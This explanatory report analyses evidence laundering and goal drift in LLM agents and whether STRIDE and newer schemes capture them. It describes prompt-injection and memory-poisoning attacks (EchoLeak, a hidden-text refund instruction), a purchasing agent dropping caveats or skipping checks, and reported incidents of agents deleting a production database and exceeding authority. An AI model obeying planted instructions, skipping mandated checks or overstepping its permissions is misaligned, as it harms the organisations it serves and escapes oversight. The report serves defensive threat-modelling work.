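# Evidence Laundering and Goal Drift in LLM Agents, and Why Conventional Threat Modelling Misses Them

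## What evidence laundering, goal drift and STRIDE are

Evidence laundering and goal drift are two ways an LLM agent can cause harm even when each of its parts works correctly. An LLM agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can plan, call tools, read the results and act again. In evidence laundering, an unchecked claim gains credibility as it passes through the agent system. In goal drift, the agent gradually departs from its original goal during a run.

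Security teams usually look for weaknesses in a design by working through a checklist. One of the most widely used, STRIDE, dates from the 1990s. Many writers on agent security say it has no category for evidence laundering or goal drift. Others answer that older security concepts cover both, or that they are design and reliability faults that shouldn't be called threats. Part of the disagreement is over terms, because writers often use one name for different failures or several names for the same one.

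### The agent loop, and where evidence and goals sit

*Every Component Passed Review*, a talk at the TROOPERS security conference, describes the agent loop in four steps. The model thinks about what to do next, acts by calling a tool (such as a database or another agent), observes the result, and repeats until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. A language model keeps no record from one call to the next, so the surrounding program, called the harness, has to supply everything it needs as text at each step. This text, called the context, contains the user's instructions, earlier tool results, messages from other agents and any notes the harness has fetched from longer-term memory.

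Contexts have a maximum length, and a long run fills them. The harness then has a model summarise the history, discards the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this context compaction, and every agent that runs for long enough has to do it (Dabirsiaghi, *Compaction Laundering*, 2026). Larger systems also divide the work among several components. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) describes a system in which a planner proposes an action, a summariser shortens the proposal, a memory module stores a still shorter version, and a safety monitor, which is another model, reads that version and approves or refuses the action. The text passed from one component to the next is a handoff. The receiving component sees that text but not the history behind it.

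*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) that draws on 683 papers, represents the agent at step t as Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ), where Θ is the model's parameters, M is memory and context, T is tools and skills, and W is workflow rules and the routing of work between agents. The survey then traces how single pieces of information move through the system. An item may go from a web page into the prompt, then into memory, the planner's context and finally the argument of a tool call. A tool's output may go into a summary, and the summary into a standing workflow rule. Any of these transfers can make the item last longer, reach further or carry more authority.

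M therefore stores an agent's evidence and its instructions together, as sentences that a model may rewrite. Each sentence of evidence has content, a provenance (the record of where the claim came from and what has happened to it since) and a verification status (whether anyone has checked it). Nothing in ordinary prose keeps these three together, so a summariser can save space by dropping a clause that states the provenance or verification status.

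### A purchasing agent

In a hypothetical example, a company instructs its purchasing agent to pay approved invoices and to check the supplier's details with the finance department before paying into a new or changed account.

In the bank-account run, a supplier emails to say, falsely, that the company's finance department has approved the supplier's new bank account. The agent's working notes correctly record that, "according to the supplier", finance has approved the account. Some hours later the context fills up and is summarised, and the summary drops "according to the supplier". The payment step reads "approved by finance", treats the condition for payment as met, and pays. The email tool delivered the email, the summariser wrote a short, readable summary, and the payment tool followed its rule.

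In the backlog run, the agent has several hundred invoices to work through, and it comes to focus its notes on the number still open. After many steps, it treats clearing invoices as its goal and skips the supplier checks it was instructed to keep. No email, document or user message contained false information or a suggestion to skip them.

In both runs, money leaves the company without a proper check. The agent in the bank-account run keeps its original goal but acts on a bad justification, while in the backlog run it has its facts right but its goal has changed.

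### What counts as evidence laundering

Hu gives the most exact account of the step that goes wrong. The claim that someone has authorised an action survives a handoff, but the status a reader needs to interpret that claim disappears, weakens or becomes detached from it. One of Hu's test items concerns a contractor's access to an analytics dashboard. Two notes describe the same action and make the same claim, but the faithful note marks the planner's assertion of authorisation as unverified, while the degraded note says only that the action is authorised. To audit summarisers and memory modules, Hu sorts their outputs into four classes: the caveat stays attached to the claim; only an attribution or a soft request to confirm remains; the authorisation is stated as plain fact; or the claim itself is missing. The summary in the bank-account run states the authorisation as plain fact.

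Hallucination differs from evidence laundering because a hallucinated claim has no source, whereas the supplier's email exists and the agent's notes report it accurately. An invented claim can gain standing in the same way if a later component stores it as a finding, but the invention and the promotion are separate events, and different checks would catch them.

Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads as data, is more similar to evidence laundering. However, the supplier's email contains an assertion and no hidden instruction. Hu distinguishes the two on the grounds that laundering needs no inserted harmful content. The loss of a claim's status may be accidental, when summarisation or memory compression degrades it, or adversarial, when an upstream component presents an unverified claim as settled. Both can occur together, as when an attacker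 plants a text and relies on a lossy handoff to hide where it came from.

Laundering also differs from false data. If a clerk had typed a wrong account number into the supplier register, the fault would have been in the entry, and each component would have given that entry the authority the register normally deserves. A laundered claim, however, may be true. If finance had approved the account after all, the payment step would still have acted only on the supplier's word. Chen and colleagues make the general point that correct content can carry unjustified authority. A test of factual accuracy at the end of the chain can therefore pass a claim that no component had grounds to rely on.

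The same survey distinguishes two problems that occur together in the bank-account run. Provenance loss removes information about an item's source, its contributor or how the system derived it. Safety-attribute laundering occurs when the transformed item then appears to have a stronger role than its origin warrants. A summary that read "finance may have approved the account, source unknown" would have lost its provenance, but a cautious payment step would still stop at it. Laundering can also happen without provenance loss, as when a system keeps the supplier's name on file next to the claim but still treats the claim as an approval. Chen and colleagues describe such cases, in which a known source receives a role it has no right to. They note that a system with permission to store a document does not thereby have permission to treat it as policy or authorisation.

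Their account of how an ordinary remark becomes an established fact in memory fits the example closely. The system removes the attribution ("according to the supplier"), promotes the status from a report to an approval, and may broaden the scope. For example, a later note might read that this supplier's account changes are approved, which would cover every change the supplier announces in future.

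### One failure, many names

Writers have not agreed on what to call any of this. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) uses "evidence laundering" for a different case, in which a compromised system issues a false record in a well-formed and validly signed envelope, and the signature gives the record credit it does not deserve. A valid signature can show who issued a record and whether anyone has altered it since, but not that the recorded event took place. In Li and Xia's case the claim is false from the start and arrives unchanged, whereas the supplier's claim changes on the way. In both cases the recipient gives the claim more credit than any check supports, which is the reason to keep one term for all such cases.

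Most of the rival names pick out a place in the system where the mistake can occur:

- Semantic laundering happens at the edge of a tool. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), a system accepts a weakly supported proposition because it has crossed an interface that the system trusts. A model asks whether it should do X, a second model behind a tool call answers yes, and the program files the answer as an observation. In the code this looks like outside evidence, although no one has observed anything new.
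- Verification-status laundering is Hu's name for the loss of the "unverified" mark in a handoff.
- Memory provenance laundering, from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), happens when an agent consolidates its memory and rewrites outside content into a form with higher authority. An agent that does nothing harmful straight away is no reassurance, because the rewritten note stays in memory for later use.
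- Compaction laundering is Dabirsiaghi's term for an attack on the summary step. Some coding agents lose the reliable record of who said what before the summarising model reads the conversation, so that text from outside can return as though the user had written it.
- Safety-attribute laundering, in the survey by Chen and colleagues, is the broadest of the names. It covers any carrier, whether a memory, a summary or a workflow rule, and strength of authority as well as breadth of reuse.
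- Description laundering appears in passing in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) and concerns the human approver, who may read the agent's own flattering account of an action when the prompt should summarise the underlying tool calls.
- Citation laundering is a looser expression from talk about scholarship. It usually means that a claim gains credit from a citation, whatever the cited work supports.

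A single incident can fit several of these names. The bank-account run is both verification-status laundering and safety-attribute laundering, and a third label would apply if the summary later went into long-term memory. The differences matter mainly for deciding what to fix. Dabirsiaghi traces the loss to ordinary program code that runs before any model sees the text, while Hu finds that models drop the caveat themselves.

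### Goal drift and its neighbours

Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, an update to the networking company's classification of AI risks, offers a working definition of goal drift, in which an agent shifts to a materially different objective without any identifiable external instruction. The agent may quietly add work that nobody authorised, replace the goal it was given, or gradually stop following its constraints and stop conditions over a long session. Cisco judges the whole run rather than a single message, and it distinguishes a brief deviation that the agent itself corrects from one that continues towards harm. If the user has to step in, that does not count as self-correction.

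Cisco uses the term goal hijacking when a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduces the new direction. Microsoft and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) use it only when an adversary redirects the agent. Microsoft defines it as adversarial instructions that look like part of the legitimate task and silently redirect the agent's final goal, without fully taking over the agent. The narrower sense is more useful because it excludes users who simply change their minds.

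Cisco separates these failures because each calls for different controls. In an investigation, though, they may be hard to tell apart, because the distinction depends on the word "identifiable". *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* uses "drift" for a change in behaviour that builds up as an agent repeatedly retrieves and reuses compromised information, which is an attack that looks like drift from outside. Evidence laundering makes goal drift harder to diagnose. Once the memory that changed an agent's behaviour has lost its source, nobody can tell whether it came from an attacker or from the agent's own earlier work, and investigators may record a hijacking as drift.

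Specification gaming is the exploitation of a badly chosen measure. If the company scored its purchasing agent by the number of invoices marked "supplier checked", the agent could score well by ticking the box without making the check, perhaps from the first invoice onwards. The remedy would be a better measure. Cisco's category of reward hacking largely overlaps with this. It covers agents that optimise for the appearance of success by gaming a metric or working around a check on their work. In the backlog run, by contrast, the instruction was sound and the agent departed from it.

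A goal mislearned in training sits in the parameters, Θ, and not in the context. A model that learned from its training examples to close tickets regardless of the consequences would bring that tendency to every run. One way to distinguish this from drift is to give a new copy of the agent the original instruction and one invoice from a supplier whose account has changed. If it skips the check at once, the fault was there before the run began. If it makes the check, something during the long run changed the original agent's behaviour. The test is imperfect because a tendency learned in training may appear only in a long context, in which case the failure is both a mislearned goal and drift.

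Breaking an instruction does not necessarily show goal drift. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Cisco classes this as excessive agency, meaning action beyond the agent's authority. It classes the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents compromised part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as excessive agency combined with reward hacking. Neither of the real incidents in Cisco's account is a case of goal drift, so the account defines the category but does not yet document a real example.

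Evidence laundering and goal drift come from separate discussions, and no single work appears to have coined the two terms together and compared them with STRIDE. The closest is *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which maps nine threats to agents onto STRIDE's categories. It lists "Objective Function Corruption & Drift" under tampering, so one entry covers both an attacker's changes to a goal and drift that may occur without an attacker.

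### STRIDE

STRIDE is a threat modelling method. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) describes threat modelling as the systematic identification of vulnerabilities, threats, attack paths and countermeasures. It is most useful early, while the design is still easy to change (Beyer, *TRACE*, 2026). Practitioners often organise it around four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good job? STRIDE helps answer the second.

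Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft. The security firm Bishop Fox dates it to the 1990s in its post *Taking Maestro in Stride*, and the technology blog Rebeladmin gives the year as 1999. The method later became part of the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's process for building secure software.

An analyst begins with a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties that deal with it and the data flows among them. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* gives everyday examples of these trust relations, such as a web server trusting its database and a gateway validating the tokens that callers present. Next, the analyst applies the six categories,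 either to each process, store, party and flow in turn (the per-element variant) or to each exchange between two of them (the per-interaction variant). Each category names a violation of one property that a secure system should have. The properties below are those that Beyer lists, and the examples come from the constructed purchasing agent.

| Category | Property violated | An instance in the purchasing system |
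|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone sends email under the finance director's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters an account number in the supplier register |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A clerk denies having ordered a payment, and no log can settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | One supplier obtains another's prices |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of sham invoices stalls the payment queue |
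| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A tool with permission only to read email gains the power to pay |

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), which applies STRIDE to cars, notes that a single threat can belong to more than one category. For example, an intruder might pose as a clerk (spoofing) to alter the register (tampering). STRIDE does not rank the threats it identifies. *QoeSiGN* (2025), a study of electronic signatures in Austria, follows the usual sequence. It starts from a diagram of the signing process, maps the components to the six categories to find threats, and then uses a separate model to score each threat's impact and likelihood. Analysts also leave out categories that don't suit the job. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, took four categories from STRIDE. It left out denial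 of service, which shows only when a program runs, and repudiation, which it treated as a matter of audit-log integrity rather than a coding weakness.

Descriptions of STRIDE differ on whether it presupposes an attacker, which matters for both failures. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* sorts the categories by the objectives of attacks, so it does presuppose one. Beyer defines them by the property that fails, and adds that this scheme does not specify the actor. The backlog run falls outside STRIDE if an attacker is required, but under Beyer's definition an analyst could at least ask whether some property, perhaps integrity, has failed.

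STRIDE's results also depend on the quality of the diagram, and Beyer counts this among the method's known weaknesses. For the purchasing agent, a careful diagram would show the supplier, the finance department and the bank as outside parties, the email tool, the model, the summariser and the payment tool as processes, and the agent's memory and the supplier register as stores. One trust boundary would run between the supplier's email and the company's systems, and another between the company and its bank. Many analysts would probably draw none between the model and the summariser, since the same company runs both with the same rights. Dabirsiaghi would draw one there, and treats compaction as a trust boundary in agents that lose the record of who said what. If the diagram showed the whole agent as one box, it would leave out the summary, and nobody would ask STRIDE's six questions about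 it.

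## The view that agents need threat categories STRIDE does not have

Supporters of new threat categories argue that STRIDE could miss both failures even if the analyst draws the purchasing agent carefully, with the summariser as a separate process and a trust boundary in front of it. The analyst could work through all six categories for every part of the diagram and find nothing wrong. These supporters generally want to keep STRIDE and add to it. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls it a good starting point that needs significant additions for agents. Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything*, the TROOPERS talk on the agent loop, keeps STRIDE for the component-oriented parts of a design and adds a review of the routes between them.

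### The purchasing agent under the six categories

Spoofing concerns false identity. The email in the bank-account run really came from the supplier, so every check on the sender passes. The supplier lied about what the finance department had done, but nobody impersonated the department. Once summarized, the claim reads as an established approval, but a sentence in a summary has no login or signature for an authentication check to test.

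Under tampering, the analyst looks for someone who could alter data without permission. The summariser alters the agent's notes, but it has permission to write to that part of the context, and shortening the notes is its job. A checksum on the stored summary would match, since the payment step reads exactly the text the summariser wrote. The analyst also cannot forbid alteration, because any agent that runs long enough has to compact its history.

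There is no repudiation problem either. The mail server holds the supplier's email, the harness has logged the summary and the payment with timestamps, and nobody denies their actions. An investigator could later use these records to reconstruct the mistake, but the money would already be gone.

There is no information disclosure. The bank receives the payment details, as it does for every invoice, and nobody receives confidential information they have no right to. There is also no denial of service, because all the components keep running.

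Elevation of privilege looks more promising, because the supplier has in effect obtained an approval that only finance can give. But analysts usually check which rights each component holds, and the email changes none of these. The payment tool already had the right to pay approved invoices, the summariser still can't pay anyone, and the supplier still has no account on the system.

The analyst has even less to find in the backlog run. No outside party does anything unusual. The agent wrote the notes about open invoices in a store it is allowed to write to, and the company's original instruction may still be unchanged at the top of the context. The payment tool uses a permission it has always had. Invoices move through the queue faster than before, which anyone monitoring availability would take as a good sign.

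The summary passes less clearly under tampering and elevation of privilege than under the other categories. An analyst could reject it as tampering if they took integrity to include the meaning of a text, or as elevation of privilege if they treated an approval as a kind of privilege. Going through the categories therefore supports only the claim that a competent analyst could apply STRIDE properly and still miss both failures. It does not establish how often analysts miss them.

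Schneider's main real-world example, an attack known as EchoLeak, is similar but is weak evidence that STRIDE lacks a category. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs showed that one email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. When the user later asked for a summary of recent mail, Copilot retrieved the email as context, followed the instructions and produced an image link with sensitive text in its address. Loading the image sent the text to the attacker. STRIDE's information disclosure category covers this result, because confidential data left the organisation. The email intake, the retrieval step, the model and the tool connectors had each passed review, so EchoLeak is good evidence that reviewers of separate components can overlook a route between them. The bank-account run is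 a better example of a missing category, although it is hypothetical.

### What a review of separate parts leaves out

Analysts usually apply STRIDE at each trust boundary, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. This means they judge one part or one exchange at a time. Each step of the bank-account run might pass such a review, because the harm comes from the sequence of steps.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) formally defines this problem as "semantic privilege escalation". It occurs when an agent's permissions cover the effect of each tool call in a series, but the combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise. A system that checks permissions one call at a time approves every call. For example, the purchasing agent is allowed to read a supplier's email and to pay an approved invoice, but together these actions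 let a supplier redirect a payment.

The steps may also be far apart in time. Chu gives a hypothetical case in which a customer sends a helpdesk agent a PDF receipt with an instruction in microscopic text to remember that one user's refunds above $500 need no verification. The agent saves this to its long-term memory. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, it retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs of the two sessions show a routine ticket and a routine refund. Schneider describes a comparable scenario with four cooperating agents, in which a supervising agent records an unauthorised account change as legitimate because every agent followed the messaging protocol.

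An attacker plants instructions in both scenarios, so neither shows a system failing unprompted. But a reviewer would have much the same difficulty if the saved note were an honest mistake. Writing to memory and reading from it are normal operations, and a reviewer who looks at only one of them cannot see that the agent never had grounds for the refund.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* similarly argues that threat classifications organised along one dimension, such as the type of attack or the component affected, hide the path by which a compromise travels. The survey instead classifies each threat by the part of the system affected, the boundary crossed, the security property violated and the kinds of agent in which researchers have tested it. This only partly achieves the critics' aim, because the scheme still includes violated properties, the basis of STRIDE, and does not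 record the order of events. An analyst could use it to note that the bank-account run involves memory and a payment, but not that a caveat disappeared between them.

Another argument is that checking who may act is nearly the same as checking whether there are grounds for acting in a conventional system, but not in an agent. In a conventional purchasing system, approval would probably be a database field that only finance staff can set, so an analyst who confirms that nobody else can write to the field has also confirmed that every approval came from finance. In the purchasing agent, approval is a phrase in a paragraph, and any text that reaches the paragraph can supply it. The analyst can still establish who may write to the context, but that no longer shows whether finance approved anything. This is probably the strongest argument for the view, because it explains why STRIDE could work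 well for decades and then fail on agents.

Chu describes the same weakness in terms of authority. An agent should rank its sources of instruction, typically with the developer first, then the operator that deploys the agent, then the user, and last the environment, which includes web pages and emails. Most agent programs put tool results into the model's context without marking how far to trust them, so text from the environment can be given the authority of a higher-ranked source. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every tool-related attack in the survey to it. The ranking is for instructions, and the supplier made an assertion, but the idea applies to assertions too. Marking text on arrival would not be enough, though, because a summariser can drop the mark, as it did in the bank-account run.

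The remaining argument is that STRIDE assumes stable behaviour. Bishop Fox considers it particularly suitable for systems whose components behave predictably and keep clearly defined roles. If a programmer writes the supplier check into ordinary code, a reviewer can read the code once and know that the check will run the same way on every invoice. In an agent, the check is a sentence whose effect depends on everything else in the model's context. A reviewer who reads that sentence on the first day learns rather little about what the agent will do after 400 invoices. Schneider argues that testing has the same limitation, because the same input can produce different outputs, so a passed test proves less than it would for ordinary software. The argument applies directly to goal drift, because the behaviour of the whole system may change while every component is still the one that the reviewer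 approved.

### Five proposed schemes

Critics of STRIDE have proposed replacements or additions. Some list threats, some divide the system into layers, and one defines the outcomes that count as failures.

The nine threats that *Securing Agentic AI* maps onto STRIDE make up a scheme called ATFAA, short for Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents:

| ATFAA threat | STRIDE category |
|---|---|
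| Reasoning path hijacking | Tampering |
| Objective function corruption and drift | Tampering |
| Knowledge and memory poisoning, and belief loops | Tampering, information disclosure |
| Unauthorised action execution | Elevation of privilege |
| Computational resource manipulation | Denial of service |
| Identity spoofing and trust exploitation | Spoofing |
| Human-agent trust manipulation | Spoofing |
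| Oversight saturation (flooding reviewers with alerts) | Denial of service |
| Governance evasion and obfuscation | Repudiation |

The table places all nine threats in STRIDE categories, which counts against the claim that STRIDE has no place for them. The paper's two authors included the mapping to help security teams fit the new threats into their existing work. A fairer complaint would be that STRIDE's categories are too general to bring the threats to mind. An analyst who reads "tampering" will think of an intruder editing a file, but perhaps not of an agent that cites its own earlier mistake as evidence. The paper does not test whether ATFAA's longer list helps. The framework is based on a literature review, theoretical analysis and consultation with seven experts, and the authors call it a foundation for later testing.

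OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common weaknesses in web applications, published a similar list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Most include a real incident, such as EchoLeak for goal hijack. Hundreds of people contributed, so the list is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it does not measure how often each problem occurs. Several entries, including identity and privilege abuse, would also fit easily into STRIDE.

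Schneider finds the OWASP list limited because it describes what can go wrong but not where in the system to look. Layered schemes address this, and the best known is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), which Huang introduced in February 2025 after finding gaps in STRIDE and five other methods. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the "agent ecosystem" in which agents interact with users and one another. Each layer has its own list of threats for the analyst to consider. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, expands these to ten layers in three domains, with cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management.

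Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM) also has seven layers, but divides the system differently: the foundation model, reasoning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the surrounding ecosystem of software and tool providers, and governance. Two areas count as separate layers only if they have independent trust boundaries and need different defences. Chu supports this with a proposition about detection. Let Rᵢ and Rⱼ be the kinds of data in which attacks on layers i and j appear, and suppose that the two have nothing in common. If a defence reads only Rᵢ and the attacker's payload appears only in Rⱼ, then

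Pr(detection with the defence) = Pr(detection without it).

The proof is short because the payload changes nothing that the defence can read. It therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the two kinds of data don't overlap, and evidence laundering makes that assumption less plausible. The supplier's claim is ordinary text in the email, the notes and the summary, so a single check that compared the texts could operate across several layers.

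LASM's more useful addition for laundering and drift is a scale of time. Chu classifies attacks by the gap between the introduction of a harmful payload and the harm:

- T1: both occur within a single call to the model.
- T2: the payload persists for some turns and takes effect in the same session.
- T3: the agent saves the payload to memory in one session and acts on it in a later one.
- T4: session boundaries do not limit the gap. T4b covers hidden triggers trained into a model, and T4a covers drift, which has no payload at all.

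In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues list 14 classes of attack and judge whether an attack has succeeded by what the agent does. The classes include retrieval poisoning, planning manipulation, objective hijacking, authorisation confusion and "denial-of-wallet", in which an attacker runs up the victim's costs. A run contains a "conversation break" if its record shows that the agent did at least one of five things: used a tool without authorisation, passed a tool unsafe arguments, acted on the authority of the wrong party, corrupted its own state or objective, or gave a wrong answer that the record links to the attack.

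Puppala and colleagues tested eight agent designs with the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 91 research questions, introducing attacks gradually over a conversation without resetting the agent. Average break rates ranged from 29% for the LangGraph design to 51% for AutoGPT. The largest share of breaks, 31%, were violations of state or objective. When the researchers turned off persistent memory in two designs, breaks from retrieval poisoning and planning manipulation fell by up to 35%. This supports the general claim that an agent's architecture matters as well as its model.

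The detailed figures need caution because some are inconsistent. One table marks direct prompt injection as successful against all eight designs, and the paper counts an attack as successful if it breaks a design in at least 30% of runs. The abstract, however, gives prompt-centred attacks a success rate below 20%.

### Where evidence laundering falls

None of the five schemes uses the term evidence laundering as this report does, though most have an entry that covers part of it. ATFAA's "belief loops" describe how a claim can gain credibility inside an agent. An attacker plants a false exception to a security rule in the agent's knowledge base. The agent relies on it to classify an intrusion as permitted, logs that conclusion, and later retrieves the log as evidence that such access is permitted. Only the first step requires an attacker, and an accidental error in the log would feed the loop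 in the same way, but ATFAA treats the whole process as poisoning. Its main remedy, cryptographic checks for unauthorised changes, would not flag a log entry that the agent had written itself.

LASM comes closest to covering the step that failed in the purchasing agent. Its memory layer includes attacks on consolidation, the process that compresses recent experience into lasting beliefs, and Chu notes that an attacker can use it to entrench false premises in the agent's memory. If the supplier's email counts as the payload, the bank-account run is a T2 case, because the payment follows within hours in the same session. It would become T3 if the summary went into long-term memory and misled a later run. A caveat lost by accident is harder to classify, because all of Chu's time classes except drift begin with somebody introducing a payload.

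OWASP's memory and context poisoning category has the same limitation. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, a security vendor's restatement of the list, describes adversaries who plant false knowledge in an agent's memory or context. That wording covers the supplier's lie but not the summary that removed its attribution. The cascading failures category may fit better, because Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe false signals that spread through automated pipelines with growing impact, and they mention no attacker. But they emphasize how far an error spreads, and laundering can do its damage in one handoff and one payment.

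MAESTRO is less useful on this point. Huang lists missing provenance for training data among the gaps in older methods, but the supplier's claim arrived while the agent was running.

AgentFence's "wrong-principal action" applies when an agent treats input from a source without authority as a higher-privilege instruction, or acts under the wrong identity or permissions. The payment step arguably did this when it treated the supplier's word as approval from finance. Because "wrong-principal action" concerns the source of authority, it could also cover a laundered claim that happened to be true, which an entry for false knowledge would not. Applying it takes judgement. Puppala and colleagues label clear cases automatically and send ambiguous ones to two reviewers, whose agreement on a sample was substantial (Cohen's κ of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

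### Where goal drift falls

The schemes differ on drift mainly in whether they require an attacker. ATFAA's entry on "objective function corruption and drift" describes gradual shifts in an agent's priorities that nobody notices because each is small. Yet all the causes it gives are forms of manipulation, such as poisoned feedback or staged interactions that reward slightly wrong behaviour. In its example, an attacker's feedback teaches a security agent to value speed over verification, until the agent treats suspicious access as an efficiency measure. The purchasing agent in the backlog run ends up in much the same state without an attacker. Because ATFAA assumes that somebody has interfered with the goal, it can classify drift as tampering.

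Huang is less consistent about whether goal misalignment requires an attacker. Huang criticises older methods for often ignoring threats in which an agent's goals become misaligned with its intended purpose, which would include unprompted drift, but the example given is a stock-trading agent that someone has corrupted so that it maximises losses. The corresponding threat in MAESTRO's list for the agent ecosystem layer is "agent goal manipulation", which Huang attributes to attackers.

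OWASP's goal hijack is also an attack. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as malicious content that changes an agent's objectives or decisions. The full OWASP list is broader, and TechRepublic includes ambiguous prompts among the causes of tool misuse. Unprompted drift would fit best under rogue agents, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

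The scope of OWASP's "rogue agents" entry is unclear, though. Its example is the "Replit meltdown", the database deletion that Cisco classes as excessive agency. Schneider takes the entry to mean agents that nobody approved but everyone relies on, which is a problem of unapproved software and has nothing to do with goals. A company could adopt the OWASP list, read the entry as Schneider does and never discuss goal drift.

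AgentFence tests whether an adversary can hijack an agent's objective, and it excludes ordinary task errors from its count of security breaks. Under its definitions, a wrong answer counts as a break only if the record links it to an attack, but a violation of the agent's objective counts without such a link. If the purchasing agent's plan showed that clearing invoices had replaced the instruction to check suppliers, the run would meet the written definition of a break even without an attack. AgentFence did not apply the definition this way, since all its tests involve attacks.

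LASM is the only scheme of the five with an explicit entry for unprompted drift, T4a, in which harmful behaviour emerges from accumulated experience with no payload and no triggering event. For some of these failures, Chu lists the attacker's position as "none". T4a is broader than goal drift as defined here, because it also includes reward hacking and goals mislearned in training. It also describes a slower process, which Chu expects to detect by comparing behaviour across hundreds of sessions, while the backlog run goes wrong within a single one. That run would be T2 by duration but T4a because it has no payload. When describing how agents plan, Chu notes that small deviations at each reasoning step can add up to a large one, but doesn't give this faster process its own timescale.

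Listing these threats has not yet led to much research on them. Chu placed 116 papers on the grid of layers and timescales, counting some more than once. Only 18 of the 144 placements fell under T4, which includes hidden triggers as well as drift. No benchmark in the survey tests T3 or T4 failures, and none of the papers offers a T4 detection method designed for the governance layer, where Chu thinks drift should be monitored. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain.

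Several of these schemes require an attacker, which weakens the case for them as remedies. Supporters of new categories object that STRIDE directs attention to intruders and broken permissions, and the backlog run has neither. A team that replaced STRIDE with ATFAA, or relied on MAESTRO's entry for goal manipulation, would have a more detailed account of how an outsider might change the agent's goal. The team would still not be clearly prompted to ask what happens to the goal over several hundred invoices when nobody interferes.

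| Scheme | Organised by | Nearest entry for evidence laundering | Nearest entry for goal drift | Covers drift without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATFAA | Type of threat | Memory poisoning and belief loops | Objective function corruption and drift | No; the causes given are all manipulation |
| MAESTRO (2025) | Layer of the system | No close match; missing provenance for training data only | Agent goal manipulation | Suggested as a gap in older methods, but the threat entry names attackers |
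| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Type of risk | Memory and context poisoning; cascading failures | Goal hijack; rogue agents | Possibly, under rogue agents |
| LASM | Layer and timescale | Attacks on memory consolidation | T4a drift | Yes, mainly across many sessions |
| AgentFence | Attack class and outcome | Wrong-principal action | Objective hijacking; violation of state or objective | The outcome definition allows it, but the tests all use attacks |

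## The view that existing security concepts already cover these failures

A defender of STRIDE could argue from ATFAA's mapping that the method can already accommodate both failures, and that analysts miss them because they read the categories too narrowly. Several recent works support this view by reinterpreting or extending STRIDE for AI. The theory of integrity, which is older than STRIDE, also supports it because it describes evidence laundering rather closely.

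### Stretching the six categories

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six letters and gives each a new meaning for AI systems. ClawAudit, the source-code auditing tool from *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, stays closer to the usual meanings but rearranges the categories around the parts of an agent program.

| STRIDE category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI | Category in ClawAudit |
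|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | Authentication and authorisation |
| Tampering | Poisoning of data or models | Prompt handling; tool and skill execution |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | Left out |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion (recovering training data through repeated queries) | Network and communication |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Left out as a category |
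| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass (getting past a model's safety training) | Permission and isolation |

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz justify STRIDE-AI's "provenance loss" category by the need to trace a model's outputs to their sources. That rationale seems to fit evidence laundering, but their example is someone who disables the logs so that nobody can find the cause of a harmful output. An analyst who followed that example would check whether the purchasing agent keeps logs, find that it does, and move on without noticing what the summary had lost. The analyst could still put the bank-account run in this category once somebody had found it.

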